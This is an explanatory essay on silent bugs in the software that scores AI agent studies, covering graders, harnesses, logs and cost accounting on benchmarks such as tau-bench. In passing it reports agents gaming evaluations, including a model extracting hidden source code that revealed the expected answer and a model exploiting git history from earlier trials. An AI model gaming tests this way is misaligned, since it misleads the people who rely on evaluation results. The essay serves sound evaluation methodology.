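# Bugs in the measuring instruments of AI agent studies: why they can favour the expected result, and how to find them before the first run

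## What is the instrument in an agent study, and what counts as a bug in it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It can search a database, run code or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Researchers study agents by giving them tasks and counting how often they succeed. Software does nearly all of this work. It sets up a simulated workplace, starts the agent, records what the agent does, decides whether the task succeeded and adds up the results. Some mistakes in this software stop the program, but others leave it running and change the results. Some researchers report that the mistakes they found in their own software would have supported the hypothesis they were testing. If that pattern is general, agent research has a bias that larger samples will not remove, and it is easiest to look for before the first experiment.

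The *instrument* of an agent study is everything that turns an agent's behaviour into a reported number: tasks, environment, harness, grader, logs and analysis code. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) uses the same word for an evaluation pipeline, and *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) uses it for the code that grades, logs, replays and versions an evaluation. An *instrument bug* is a defect that makes the instrument record something other than what its designers specified.

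### One session, from task text to published number

In an invented study, a team simulates the support desk of an online shop. Customers come back with new requests, so a fact from one conversation can be useful in a later one. Half of the agents have a memory tool, which saves notes and loads them when the next conversation starts, and the other half don't. The team expects memory to help. Each half is an *arm* of the study, and one run of one agent on one task is a *session*. In one task, a customer asks the agent to send order 4471 to her work address and tell her the new delivery date.

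The session begins with the task text, which can leave out something the grader later requires. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example from the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. A task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. The guide also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which the text told the agent to reach a stated score. The grader passed only agents that exceeded that score, so models that followed the instruction lost points.

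The next part is the environment, which here means the order database and the software that plays the customer. Every session should start from the same clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a record of file changes) left behind by earlier trials. In the memory study, the same leak would give agents without the memory tool a form of memory and shrink the difference between the arms. An environment can also return wrong information. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether agents keep to the rules when they contact people for a small firm, the simulated database ignored field names it did not recognise, so a query meant to filter the list returned all 415 people on it.

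The harness starts the agent, feeds it the task, carries out its actions and records them. It can cut sessions short, lose a tool's reply or run the two arms with different settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that when models of comparable frontier capability do long tasks, the harness often determines performance more than the model does. The memory tool is part of the harness. If a wrong file path keeps the notes from loading, neither group of agents has memory, and the only difference between them is that one has a tool that doesn't work.

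Logs should record everything the agent does. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that researchers need logs because shortcuts and benchmark artifacts can inflate or deflate a pass-or-fail score. But logs can be wrong too. Liu found the grader's actions listed among the agent's own in 68% of 2,334 records from an airline customer-service benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence of tool calls appeared even though the agent had called no tools.

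The grader, which may be code, a model or a person, decides whether the session succeeded. For order 4471, it should check the address in the database and the date in the agent's last message. Checking only the message would not be enough, because an agent can report a change it never made. Graders can also reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, in part because the grader expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". The score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a move to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic does not report the effects of these two changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the 53-point rise came from the bug fixes.

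Analysis code then turns passes and failures into the published figure, such as "memory raises success by 8 points". In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, a summary view left out one of the scored rules, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. A second error counted messages that a safeguard had blocked as completed contacts. This reversed the result of the study's ablation, a comparison that removes one component to see what it contributes.

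### Consistent and wrong

Two identical sessions can end differently because a model's output varies from run to run. This is random error, which *Random error*, a glossary entry from the calibration company Beamex, defines as the result of one measurement minus the mean of many measurements of the same value. Beamex's *Systematic error* defines systematic error as that mean minus the true value, and in a measuring instrument it is also called bias. For the memory study, the true value is the success rate that an instrument working as specified would show over a very large number of sessions.

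With 200 independent sessions in each arm and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 percentage points. Running four times as many sessions would halve this error but would not stop a faulty grader from passing wrong answers.

*Reliability* means that scoring the same session again, or having a second person score it, gives the same result. *Validity* means that the score measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a grader that checks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the substring "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so it is perfectly reliable but not valid. No statistic of agreement between raters could expose the mistake, because the grader is the only rater and always gives the same answer the same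 score.

Substring graders can do badly on real answers as well as toy examples. Caban cites a measurement by Gurram in which such a grader agreed with each of two human annotators at κ = 0.049, while the annotators agreed with each other at κ = 0.835. κ is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was one grader in one setting, and others may do better. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a set of experiments on agent programs, lists substring checks among pitfalls that each produced a false result at least once. It illustrates the problem with a tool called "activate_skill", which contains the string "kill".

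Bugs like this can also occur without text matching. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), a test script ran a verification program on 16 tampered inputs and counted any nonzero exit code as a correct refusal. It reported 16 refusals out of 16, but the program had failed to start every time. This was a *silent failure*, a malfunction that returns a plausible value instead of an error.

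### Misleading scores that are not bugs

Whether something counts as a bug depends on what the designers specified, which is a good reason to write the specification down. If it reads "the answer states that Paris is the capital", the substring grader has a bug, because it does not check what the answer states about Paris. If the specification is only that "the answer contains the word Paris", the code is correct but the measure is a poor choice. ROUGE, a common score for summaries, is a similarly poor choice for judging whether a summary is true. El Filali and Bedar point out that it counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference, and that a high score does not guarantee factual accuracy.

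Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, the airline benchmark that HAL uses. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The grader may be applying its rule correctly when this happens, and Zhu and colleagues ask whether the rule is right. Liu takes the rule as given and asks whether the published pipeline applied it. Only a failure to apply the rule counts as an instrument bug here. A study can have a bad rule, a bug or both, and comparing the code with the specification will find only the bugs.

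A contaminated task is one whose answer the agent has already met, in training or in its instructions. HAL withdrew the results of one harness after its own log analysis found benchmark tasks among the worked examples that the harness supplied. Even when a grader scores such sessions correctly, the successes are weak evidence of ability. In the memory study, agents may use notes about a returning customer, because the effect of those notes is what the study measures. But if order 4471 appears twice in the task list by mistake, agents with memory can copy their earlier answer, so the duplicate is a bug.

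METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the evaluation result by exploiting bugs in the environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Cheating is therefore something the agent does, while a bug is there whether or not any agent exploits it. An agent can also benefit from a bug without cheating. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that had developed a habit of adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This habit happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared.

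Sometimes people agree on what the agent did but disagree on how to count it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half of the time. When METR estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on the rule for counting such attempts.

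| Rule for cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The gap between the three figures comes from applying three scoring rules to the same set of sessions, not from a bug. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. The team with the memory tool could face the same choice on a smaller scale, and it should choose its scoring rule before it knows which arm cheats more.

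### Which way a bug pushes

A bug can be said to push a result toward the expected outcome only if the team recorded its expectation before seeing the results. Afterwards, almost any result can look like the one they expected. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) registered a prediction before a set of sessions in which coding agents wrote their own alarm checks. It predicted that checks written with knowledge of their purpose would still miss at least 30% of cases, and at least 20 percentage points more than a general monitor. The prediction failed, which was clear because it gave specific numbers.

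The effect of a bug is D₁ − D₀, where D₁ is the difference between the arms with the bug present and D₀ is the difference after its repair, with everything else unchanged. The memory team predicted a positive difference, so a positive effect makes the bug *favourable* and a negative effect makes it *unfavourable*. Suppose the buggy instrument shows memory ahead by 8 points. If the repaired one shows 3, the bug was favourable by 5 points. If the repaired one shows 12, the bug was unfavourable by 4, even though the buggy result also agreed with the hypothesis. For a team that had predicted no difference, a favourable bug brings the difference closer to zero.

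The subtraction is most reliable when both figures come from the same saved sessions. If a repair requires new sessions, the comparison includes random error, which may give a small effect the wrong sign.

Whether a defect favours the expected result can depend on the study. HAL ran nine models on the airline benchmark with two harnesses, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the all-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist trailed by 13 points. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the Generalist often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger it. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's sessions and 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing sessions under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent, the two harnesses tied overall.

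This bug would favour a team that had predicted that generality reduces accuracy, but not one that had predicted that a general agent would keep up. The memory study could have the same fault if agents with memory saved a last note when the harness was waiting for a closing signal. That would count against the team's hypothesis and in favour of a rival team's hypothesis that note-taking distracts agents from the customer. Counting the bugs that favoured the expected result therefore requires knowing what each study's researchers had predicted.

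### When a bug comes to light

A bug can surface at any of six stages, and the stages differ in what the researchers already know about their result.

| Stage | What happens | What the researchers know of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | They write the specification, tasks and scoring rules | Nothing |
| Pre-run check | They test the instrument before any session that counts as data | Nothing |
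| Smoke run | They rehearse with real agents and exclude the results | An impression, from sessions that will not count |
| Main run | They collect the data | Whatever they look at as it arrives |
| Analysis | They compare the arms | The result |
| Outside review | Other people recompute it from released material | The published result |

At the design stage, Anthropic judges a task by whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. Before the run, a *known-answer test* can check the grader by giving it a reference solution that should pass. Smoke runs find bugs that only a live agent will trigger. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents rehearsed for 65.5 hours and exposed more than a dozen instances of one type of defect, in which a signal of success referred to the wrong object. In one instance,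 a simulation exited normally after a fatal input error.

Bugs found later did more harm. The *Intent Drift* study invalidated six pilot runs after finding three faults in its simulated database. It discarded another 45 after finding a fourth, which had made widened searches return the fifty records that complied best with the rules. The researchers found that fault only because they were looking for ways the instrument might be protecting the agent. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), mechanical checks caught three defects before any number reached a results file, but another survived until the final review of the completed analysis, after every session that counted had run. The HAL errors lasted until outside review. HAL's maintainers reproduced them and posted notices within five weeks of Liu's report, but left the archived numbers unchanged.

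From the analysis stage onward, the researchers know whether they like the result. If they search harder for errors after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one (*asymmetric scrutiny*), the bugs they find at this stage are not a representative sample of all the bugs present.

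## How can a broken instrument return a believable score?

People seldom look for a bug when an instrument fails silently, because they have no reason to suspect one. Agent studies are especially vulnerable because so many of their scores are pass or fail. A thermometer with a loose wire may show −200 degrees, which nobody will believe. But when a pass/fail grader breaks, either output is still a possible score, and the verdicts average to a success rate between 0% and 100% however many are wrong.

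The wrong value often comes from a sensible rule applied to a case its programmer did not anticipate. A program may fill in a zero where a grade is missing, use a default where nobody supplied an argument, or grade a reply that the harness cut off halfway. The best-documented examples come from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. They are well documented partly because outsiders can download session records for both benchmarks and recompute the scores, not necessarily because these benchmarks have more bugs than others.

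### Missing verdicts

On HAL's airline leaderboard, about half of the Generalist agent's sessions never reached the grader because of the way the agent ends a conversation. This cut its success rate on the database tasks from 0.43 to 0.30.

τ-bench's grader waits until the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or the simulated customer answers with a stop marker. The Generalist works through the request in its own loop, sends one closing message and exits. If it transferred the customer along the way, the grader runs. Otherwise the simulated customer usually does not answer the closing message with the stop marker, so nothing further happens. The grader never compares the databases, and the record keeps a reward of zero. These sessions had not broken off early. They contain a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, and they end with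 a message to the customer.

Liu graded the missing sessions by replaying the agent's recorded actions through the benchmark's code. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up. The benchmark passes those whenever the session leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent has done nothing. Tool-Calling benefits from the same leniency, which keeps the comparison fair, but 0.43 is a generous estimate of what the Generalist can do. The tasks that require a change to the database give better evidence of lost successes. On those tasks, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in all 23 of the ungraded sessions that passed, the agent's own tool calls include the required change, so HAL had recorded failures on tasks the agent had solved.

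After regrading, the Generalist ties with Tool-Calling only when the nine models are pooled. It still trails with seven of them, mostly by a few points, and leads by about ten points with the other two. Each model's figure for the Generalist comes from 40 to 82 sessions, too few to settle the small differences. But grading every session reverses the order in 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons among the 27 archived runs of the two harnesses.

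To find out which sessions the grader had reached, Liu searched the records for actions the grader leaves behind. The first version of this search counted a session as graded only if those actions came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 graded Generalist sessions in which they came in the middle. Liu later posted a correction, and the shares of graded sessions given earlier are the corrected ones.

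A lost verdict can also be recorded as a success. Gilda and Gilda (2026) built a 3,700-line harness to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks, which they describe in *Position*, an essay on how far and how long people should trust evaluation scores. The harness had an evaluation client in Python and a backend in Go. One side computed whether a script had succeeded, but a parameter's default value on the other side masked that verdict, so the system recorded every script failure as a success. The essay does not include the code, but a simple bug of this kind would be a function that assumes success unless it receives a verdict, called by a program that sends the verdict under a name the function does not read.

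Unit tests (which check one piece of code at a time), integration tests (which check pieces together) and inspection of the output all failed to reveal the bug. Gilda and Gilda found it only through what they call forensic analysis of the database. They give no figure for its effect on the scores.

### Graders that change what they grade

τ-bench's grader needs a correct database to compare with the agent's. It starts by taking a hash of the agent's database, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It then resets the database, carries out the reference solution, takes another hash and compares the two. The verdict it returns is right. But the grader does this work in the same environment the agent used, and it doesn't clean up. Afterwards the database holds the reference solution, and the list of executed actions includes the grader's.

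HAL stored that list, so its public records mix the grader's actions with the agent's. This did not affect the scores, but it made the records poor evidence of what the agents did. Liu replayed the stored actions to check whether they led to the recorded reward. They did in 70% of the records whose reference solution has at least two actions before the conversation ends. Removing the grader's actions before the replay raised this to 92%. Deleting the end of each record is not enough to remove them, because in some sessions the harness added its closing message after the grader had run. Anyone who counts the actions in these records, or trains a model on them, is partly using the grader's behaviour.

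The leftover database can do more harm. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) tests whether results change with the language the simulated customer writes in. The experiment used 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, four agents, six models playing the customer, two languages and three repetitions, for a total of 4,320 sessions. Chen's harness ran its own scoring after each session ended, but by then the benchmark's grader had run and left the reference solution in the database. The harness therefore compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would pass the database check.

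Chen could not rerun the sessions, because the company serving the models offered neither fixed random seeds nor frozen model versions. But the harness had saved every tool call, and Chen replayed them against a clean database. The number of sessions that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires certain text in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

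The evidence supports the lower figure. All 33,402 tool replies in the replay matched the archived ones character for character. Sessions that stop at the step limit never pass through the faulty code, and the replay reproduced the labels of all 137 of them. The changes were also all in the direction expected from how the bug works, since 1,244 sessions had passed only because of it and none had failed because of it.

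The effect differed from agent to agent. The last column below is calculated from Chen's success rates.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Fall, in points | Share of real failures recorded as passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 | 70% |

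When a bug only turns failures into passes, an agent's gain depends on how often it really fails and how many of those failures the rest of the scoring still catches. Here, a session still counted as a failure if the required text was missing or the agent reached the step limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash usually ended the conversation and said what the task required, even when it had left the database wrong, so the bug hid nearly all of its failures. Qwen3.8-Flash failed more often, but the scoring still caught almost a third of its failures.

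This changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, although its lead of 0.28 points over Qwen3.7-Plus was well within random error. After the correction it ranked third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The data do not show which of the new top two is better, and they cover only 30 tasks and one provider, so they are weak grounds for ranking the models in general. The bug also affected tasks unevenly. One task lost no passes in the correction, the median task lost 19.1 points, and nine tasks lost more than 40 points.

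Chen attributes the fault to both the benchmark's grader and the harness. The grader has an unsafe side effect, but the benchmark's own runner still produces correct scores because it uses the verdict once and never reads the database again. Only a harness that scores the same session again gets the wrong answer. Chen found the problem by testing the grader itself, for instance by checking that the database still holds the agent's work after a session ends. Scoring one finished session twice would also have exposed it.

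### Old sessions, new graders

τ²-bench has a safer design. *SpeechGym* trains voice agents and uses the τ²-bench grader unchanged. According to *SpeechGym* (2026), the grader replays the reference solution in a fresh environment and compares the resulting database with the agent's. This leaves the agent's environment alone. It works only if the fresh environment has everything that the original had.

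The way τ²-bench combines its checks makes a mistake here expensive. It has five of them, each worth 0 or 1: whether the database is right, whether the replies contain the required information, whether the agent made the required changes with the correct arguments, whether the customer's device ends in the right state, and whether certain statements about the conversation are true. Each task uses some of the five, and the score is their product:

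R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A single wrong 0 therefore fails the whole session, however well the agent did on the other checks.

τ²-bench also has a command that applies a newer grader to saved sessions, so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu tried it on four files from the telecom tasks, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. One went from 0.99 to 0.17. The agents behind these files had worked in solo mode, in which there is no simulated customer and the agent operates the customer's tools as well as its own. The command recognised solo mode by looking for one particular agent name, and these files had a slightly different one. It therefore built an environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to such a tool returned a "not found" message. Since release 1.0.1 the command has responded to a mismatch like this with a warning and carried on. It did so here and printed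 a score at the end. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause.

Somebody watching the screen might have seen the warnings and stopped, but the warnings would not have appeared with the score in a table or a paper. A drop of 82 points would make most people suspicious if they had the old score to compare it with, but without it they would see 0.17 as just a poor result on a hard benchmark.

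Regrading can also reorder a leaderboard when the command works as intended. Release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable. Applying the new criteria to four older files changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction, and reversed the order of two models. The change to the banking tasks did come with such a warning, and that regrade moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu counts all three regrades, telecom, airline and banking, as one type of instrument error. Only the telecom regrade is a bug in the sense used here, because in the other two the grader did what its designers had specified. The risk with those two is that someone unknowingly compares scores from different versions.

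When software changes quickly, it is easy to compare scores from incompatible versions by mistake. Gilda and Gilda revised the output format of their harness 13 times in five weeks, each time because an analysis needed information that the old format lacked. They warn that without version labels, an analysis script will make this mistake without any warning.

### Costs counted twice

HAL reports each run's cost as well as its success rate, because an agent that is slightly better but ten times as expensive may not be worth using. Its harness logs model calls in layers. A wrapper function calls the provider's software, and the logging library records both, each with the same response and number of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). HAL added up all the entries, so it counted the same call twice wherever both layers appeared.

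In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the reported usage was exactly double the true figure, and in 46 it was correct. The error depended on the provider and the software a harness used to reach it, so it distorted comparisons between agents in a way that doubling every cost would not have. On the coding benchmark SciCode, all ten runs of the simplest harness had correct costs, while most runs of the other two harnesses had costs reported at about twice the true figure. A study of whether elaborate harnesses are worth the money would have used costs that were inflated mainly for the elaborate ones.

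Before HAL posted its notices, nothing on the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* indicated this error. The page listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, twice its true cost of $74.99. Other runs of the same model on the same fifty tasks were listed at $69.78 to $180.49, so either figure would have looked normal. The page's warning about costs concerned discounts for repeated text. Liu identified the error by comparing the reported usage with the sum over all logged calls. The two matched in 133 of the 134 runs, which showed that HAL was adding up both layers.

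### Sound parts, wrong result

HAL's history suggests that even careful researchers can make these errors. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) presented a shared harness intended partly to eliminate common implementation bugs. They also released the session records that made Liu's audit possible. They had noticed the duplicate log entries and removed them when preparing transcripts for their own log analysis, but the code that computed the cost column did not remove them.

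Liu argues that each decision behind the HAL errors made sense by itself. Adding up every logged call is a natural way to avoid missing one. A grade for a whole conversation should wait until the conversation ends, and an agent that has finished its work may reasonably send a last message and exit. The error appeared when one team's rule for ending a conversation was applied to another team's agent. Liu thinks a reviewer who read either part's code alone would probably have approved it. In Chen's similar case, the grader returned the right verdict, and scoring a session after it has ended is ordinary. In Gilda and Gilda's harness, the error arose at the boundary between two programming languages.

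Liu therefore expects more such errors in leaderboards that nobody has recomputed. That seems plausible to me because many benchmarks wait for an ending signal, and each new harness can end a conversation in its own way. But the audit covered two leaderboards, too few to estimate how common the errors are.

A score does not show how the software produced it. Reproducing the score may not reveal a bug either, because running the same code again reproduces the same bug. Every row in the earlier copy of HAL's airline page has a tick for "verified", meaning that HAL's team had reproduced the result. Liu found each of the errors by recomputing a published number from more detailed records, and Chen, and Gilda and Gilda, also had to examine more than the score. Often the information that would have raised the alarm exists but is not published. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would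 have asked about the other 49%. None of the 50 repositories in an audit that Liu cites reports its failed or skipped runs.

A working instrument can also return a score that looks wrong. Gilda and Gilda noticed that their agents' scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result, and they suspected a fault in the harness because the ceiling was so regular. But the ceiling was real. The language model kept choosing the same embedding model (a model that turns text into lists of numbers), and that choice determined the ceiling. Changing the harness until the ceiling disappeared would have introduced a bug. The bug that recorded failures as successes, by contrast, had produced nothing that looked odd.

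Finding an error does not correct numbers already published and copied. After confirming Liu's three findings, HAL posted notices saying that costs are too high by uneven amounts, that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and that users should remove the grader's actions from the records. By 3 November 2026, HAL had not recalculated the costs, and anyone who had downloaded the records before the notices appeared would have no warning. By that date, the maintainers of τ-bench had not replied about the underlying problem, and the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied about the telecom problem, for which a volunteer's fix was still waiting for approval.

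These cases show that silent failures can be large. They probably overstate the typical size, since a bug that moves a score by half a point is harder to notice and less likely to become a paper. They do not by themselves show that bugs tend to favour the expected result. The missing grades at HAL lowered the scores of an agent that HAL's own team had built. Chen's bug raised every agent's score, but the experiment was about the customer's language, and a breakdown by agent and task does not show whether the bug favoured the expected difference between languages. Gilda and Gilda do not say which of the approaches they compared benefited from their bug. The mistake in Liu's first search did exaggerate the problem Liu was reporting, because it counted graded sessions as ungraded, but it is a single error, and Liu had not recorded a prediction to judge it against.

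## When does a bug create a false effect instead of noise?

Suppose memory has no effect on task success in the support-desk study, and agents in both arms complete 60% of their tasks. Agents without notes have to ask customers for the same details again, so their conversations run longer, and the harness fails to save some of the longest ones. It loses 20% of the control arm's sessions and records them as failures. If the lost sessions succeeded as often as the others, the control arm's measured success rate is 0.8 × 60% = 48%, and memory appears to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points.

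With 200 sessions in each arm, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 4.9 points

The gap is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which passes the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 sessions in each arm, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the gap is then about 5.4 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval for the benefit of memory narrows from 2–22 points to 8–16 points, although the true benefit is zero. A team that doubted the first result and repeated the study with more sessions would become more confident in a false effect.

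Survey statisticians call this the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a survey run through Facebook whose confidence intervals were so narrow that they had essentially no chance of coming close to the true vaccination rate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that z can grow with the square root of the sample size when the people who answer an election poll differ from those who don't. In the memory study, too, running five times as many sessions multiplies z by √5, or about 2.2.

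### The same bug in both arms

If the harness loses 20% of the sessions in both arms and counts them as failures, two arms with a true success rate of 60% both show 48%, and no gap appears. If memory really raises success from 50% to 60%, the arms show 40% and 48%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. With 200 sessions in each arm, z falls from 2.0 to 1.6, and the team may wrongly conclude that memory doesn't help.

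Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out the general rule. For each arm, let p be the true success rate, α the share of real failures that the instrument records as successes, and β the share of real successes that it records as failures. The recorded success rate is (1 − β)p + α(1 − p), which differs from the true rate by

b = α(1 − p) − βp

The error in the recorded gap between two arms is the difference between their values of b. When the harness loses only control sessions, b is −12 points in the control arm and zero in the memory arm, so the recorded gap is 12 points too large.

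When α and β are the same in both arms, the recorded gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β. With 20% of sessions lost, that factor is 0.8. A true gap of zero stays zero. To create an effect on average, a bug must be correlated with the arm, meaning it corrupts a larger share of the successes, or of the failures, in one arm than in the other. A bug that hits sessions at random may still affect one arm more by chance. The standard error accounts for this if the bug hits each session independently, but not if an outage wipes out a whole afternoon of runs from the same arm.

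Epidemiologists face the same problem when a test misses some cases of a disease. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls errors equally likely in both groups "non-differential" and notes that, with some exceptions, they bias an estimate towards no effect. When the error rates differ, the direction of the bias depends on which group has more missed cases. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the estimated odds ratio, a measure of the vaccine's effect, was typically 9% too high when tests caught 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated. When these rates were swapped, it was 4% too low.

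A scorer's high overall accuracy is little protection against a false effect. Crayton asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then sent follow-up messages that either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or expressed confidence that it knew the answer. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In an audit of 288 replies, it agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time. But across 300 matched cases, expressing confidence raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with the neutral follow-up according to the scorer's labels, and by 2.3 points according to the reference rater's (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8).

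The reference rater was itself a language model, so the 2.3-point figure is not certain to be correct, although a second model from another company gave the same result. Two other comparisons in the study had the same direction under all three sets of labels. The fault here was grading errors rather than a coding mistake, but both distort a comparison in the same way.

### Code that treats both arms alike

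A bug can affect one arm more than the other even if no line of code distinguishes between them. Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader misreads dates and rejects every correct answer on 20 of the tasks. If one agent solves all 20 of those tasks and the other solves five, their scores are 40 and 55. The grader applies the same rules to both agents, but the bug creates a 15-point gap because they solved different tasks.

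*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which examines how well a language model can judge successive versions of an agent, makes this distinction formally. A judge may be equally likely to err on a given task and outcome for every version, yet still miss more of the new version's successes overall because that version solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, similarly notes that an audit of finished work can create a false difference between the arms if it catches one kind of defect better than another, but not if it misses the same share of defects in both arms.

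Differences in behaviour can have the same effect. Many harnesses limit the length of a model's reply, and a limit that is the same for every model mostly hurts those that write the most. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing the source code of documents, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 11.8% of Qwen's attempts but very few by Grok, the leading model. When the researchers reran 1,947 truncated attempts from several models with a limit four times as high, 77% produced a document that compiled. They estimate that Grok would still lead under the higher limit, but that its advantage over the models most affected by truncation would roughly halve.

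A length limit can also reverse a conclusion. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a small language model and counted the problems it could solve before training but not afterwards. In one arm, the model learned from a stronger model's solutions and picked up its wordy style. The share of answers that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and the most effective training method appeared to be the most destructive. Xu and colleagues noticed because they had logged truncation at every stage of training, and they left that arm's count out of their analysis. They had included the arm as a positive control, a condition expected to work, so the error went against their expectation.

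### 217 to 0

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Jeff Otterson of Arizona State University describes a length limit that favoured one of the study's hypotheses. The study is about tests that language models write for code. To assess the tests, a program makes many copies of the code, each with one small defect. These copies are called mutants, and the tests kill a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

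One model, the Tester, writes a first set of tests. Another, the Critic, receives a list of the mutants that survived and writes more tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. Otterson compared three arms, all with Claude Sonnet 5 as the Tester. The first had no Critic, the second used Claude Sonnet 5 as the Critic, and the third used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Before any paid run, Otterson registered the hypotheses that adding the Claude Critic would kill more mutants than using the Tester alone, and that the OpenAI Critic would kill more than the Claude Critic. Each arm ran once on each of five Python projects.

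Running the tests determined whether a mutant died, so no model judged another model's work. Otterson chose this design to avoid the bias models can have towards their own output. But the harness still had to pass each Critic's reply to the tests, and it treated the two Critics differently.

To compare the Critics, the analysis counted the mutants that one arm killed and the other missed. If neither arm has an advantage, each such mutant is like the toss of a fair coin. There were 217 of them, and the arm with the OpenAI Critic had killed every one. The probability of a result this one-sided in either direction is

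p = 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶

The harness capped Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens and set no cap for the OpenAI model. Claude was also the wordier Critic, producing 6.7 times as many tokens in a later experiment with the same two models. When a reply reached the cap, the harness received an incomplete test file, rejected it with a note that did not mention truncation, and recorded no kills for the Critic. On a project called packaging, this happened in both of the Claude Critic's rounds.

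All 217 mutants came from two projects, 32 from packaging and 185 from attrition-risk-ml. Otterson raised the cap, added a check for truncated replies and reran the affected cells (a cell is one arm on one project). On packaging, the arm with the Claude Critic now killed 68 of 69 mutants, the same number as the arm with the OpenAI Critic. On attrition-risk-ml, an unrelated fault repeatedly froze the reruns, and Otterson recorded the cell as missing after four failed attempts. In the corrected analysis, the two arms disagreed on only five mutants, all from one project and all in favour of the OpenAI Critic. The p-value rose to 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the registered threshold of 0.05.

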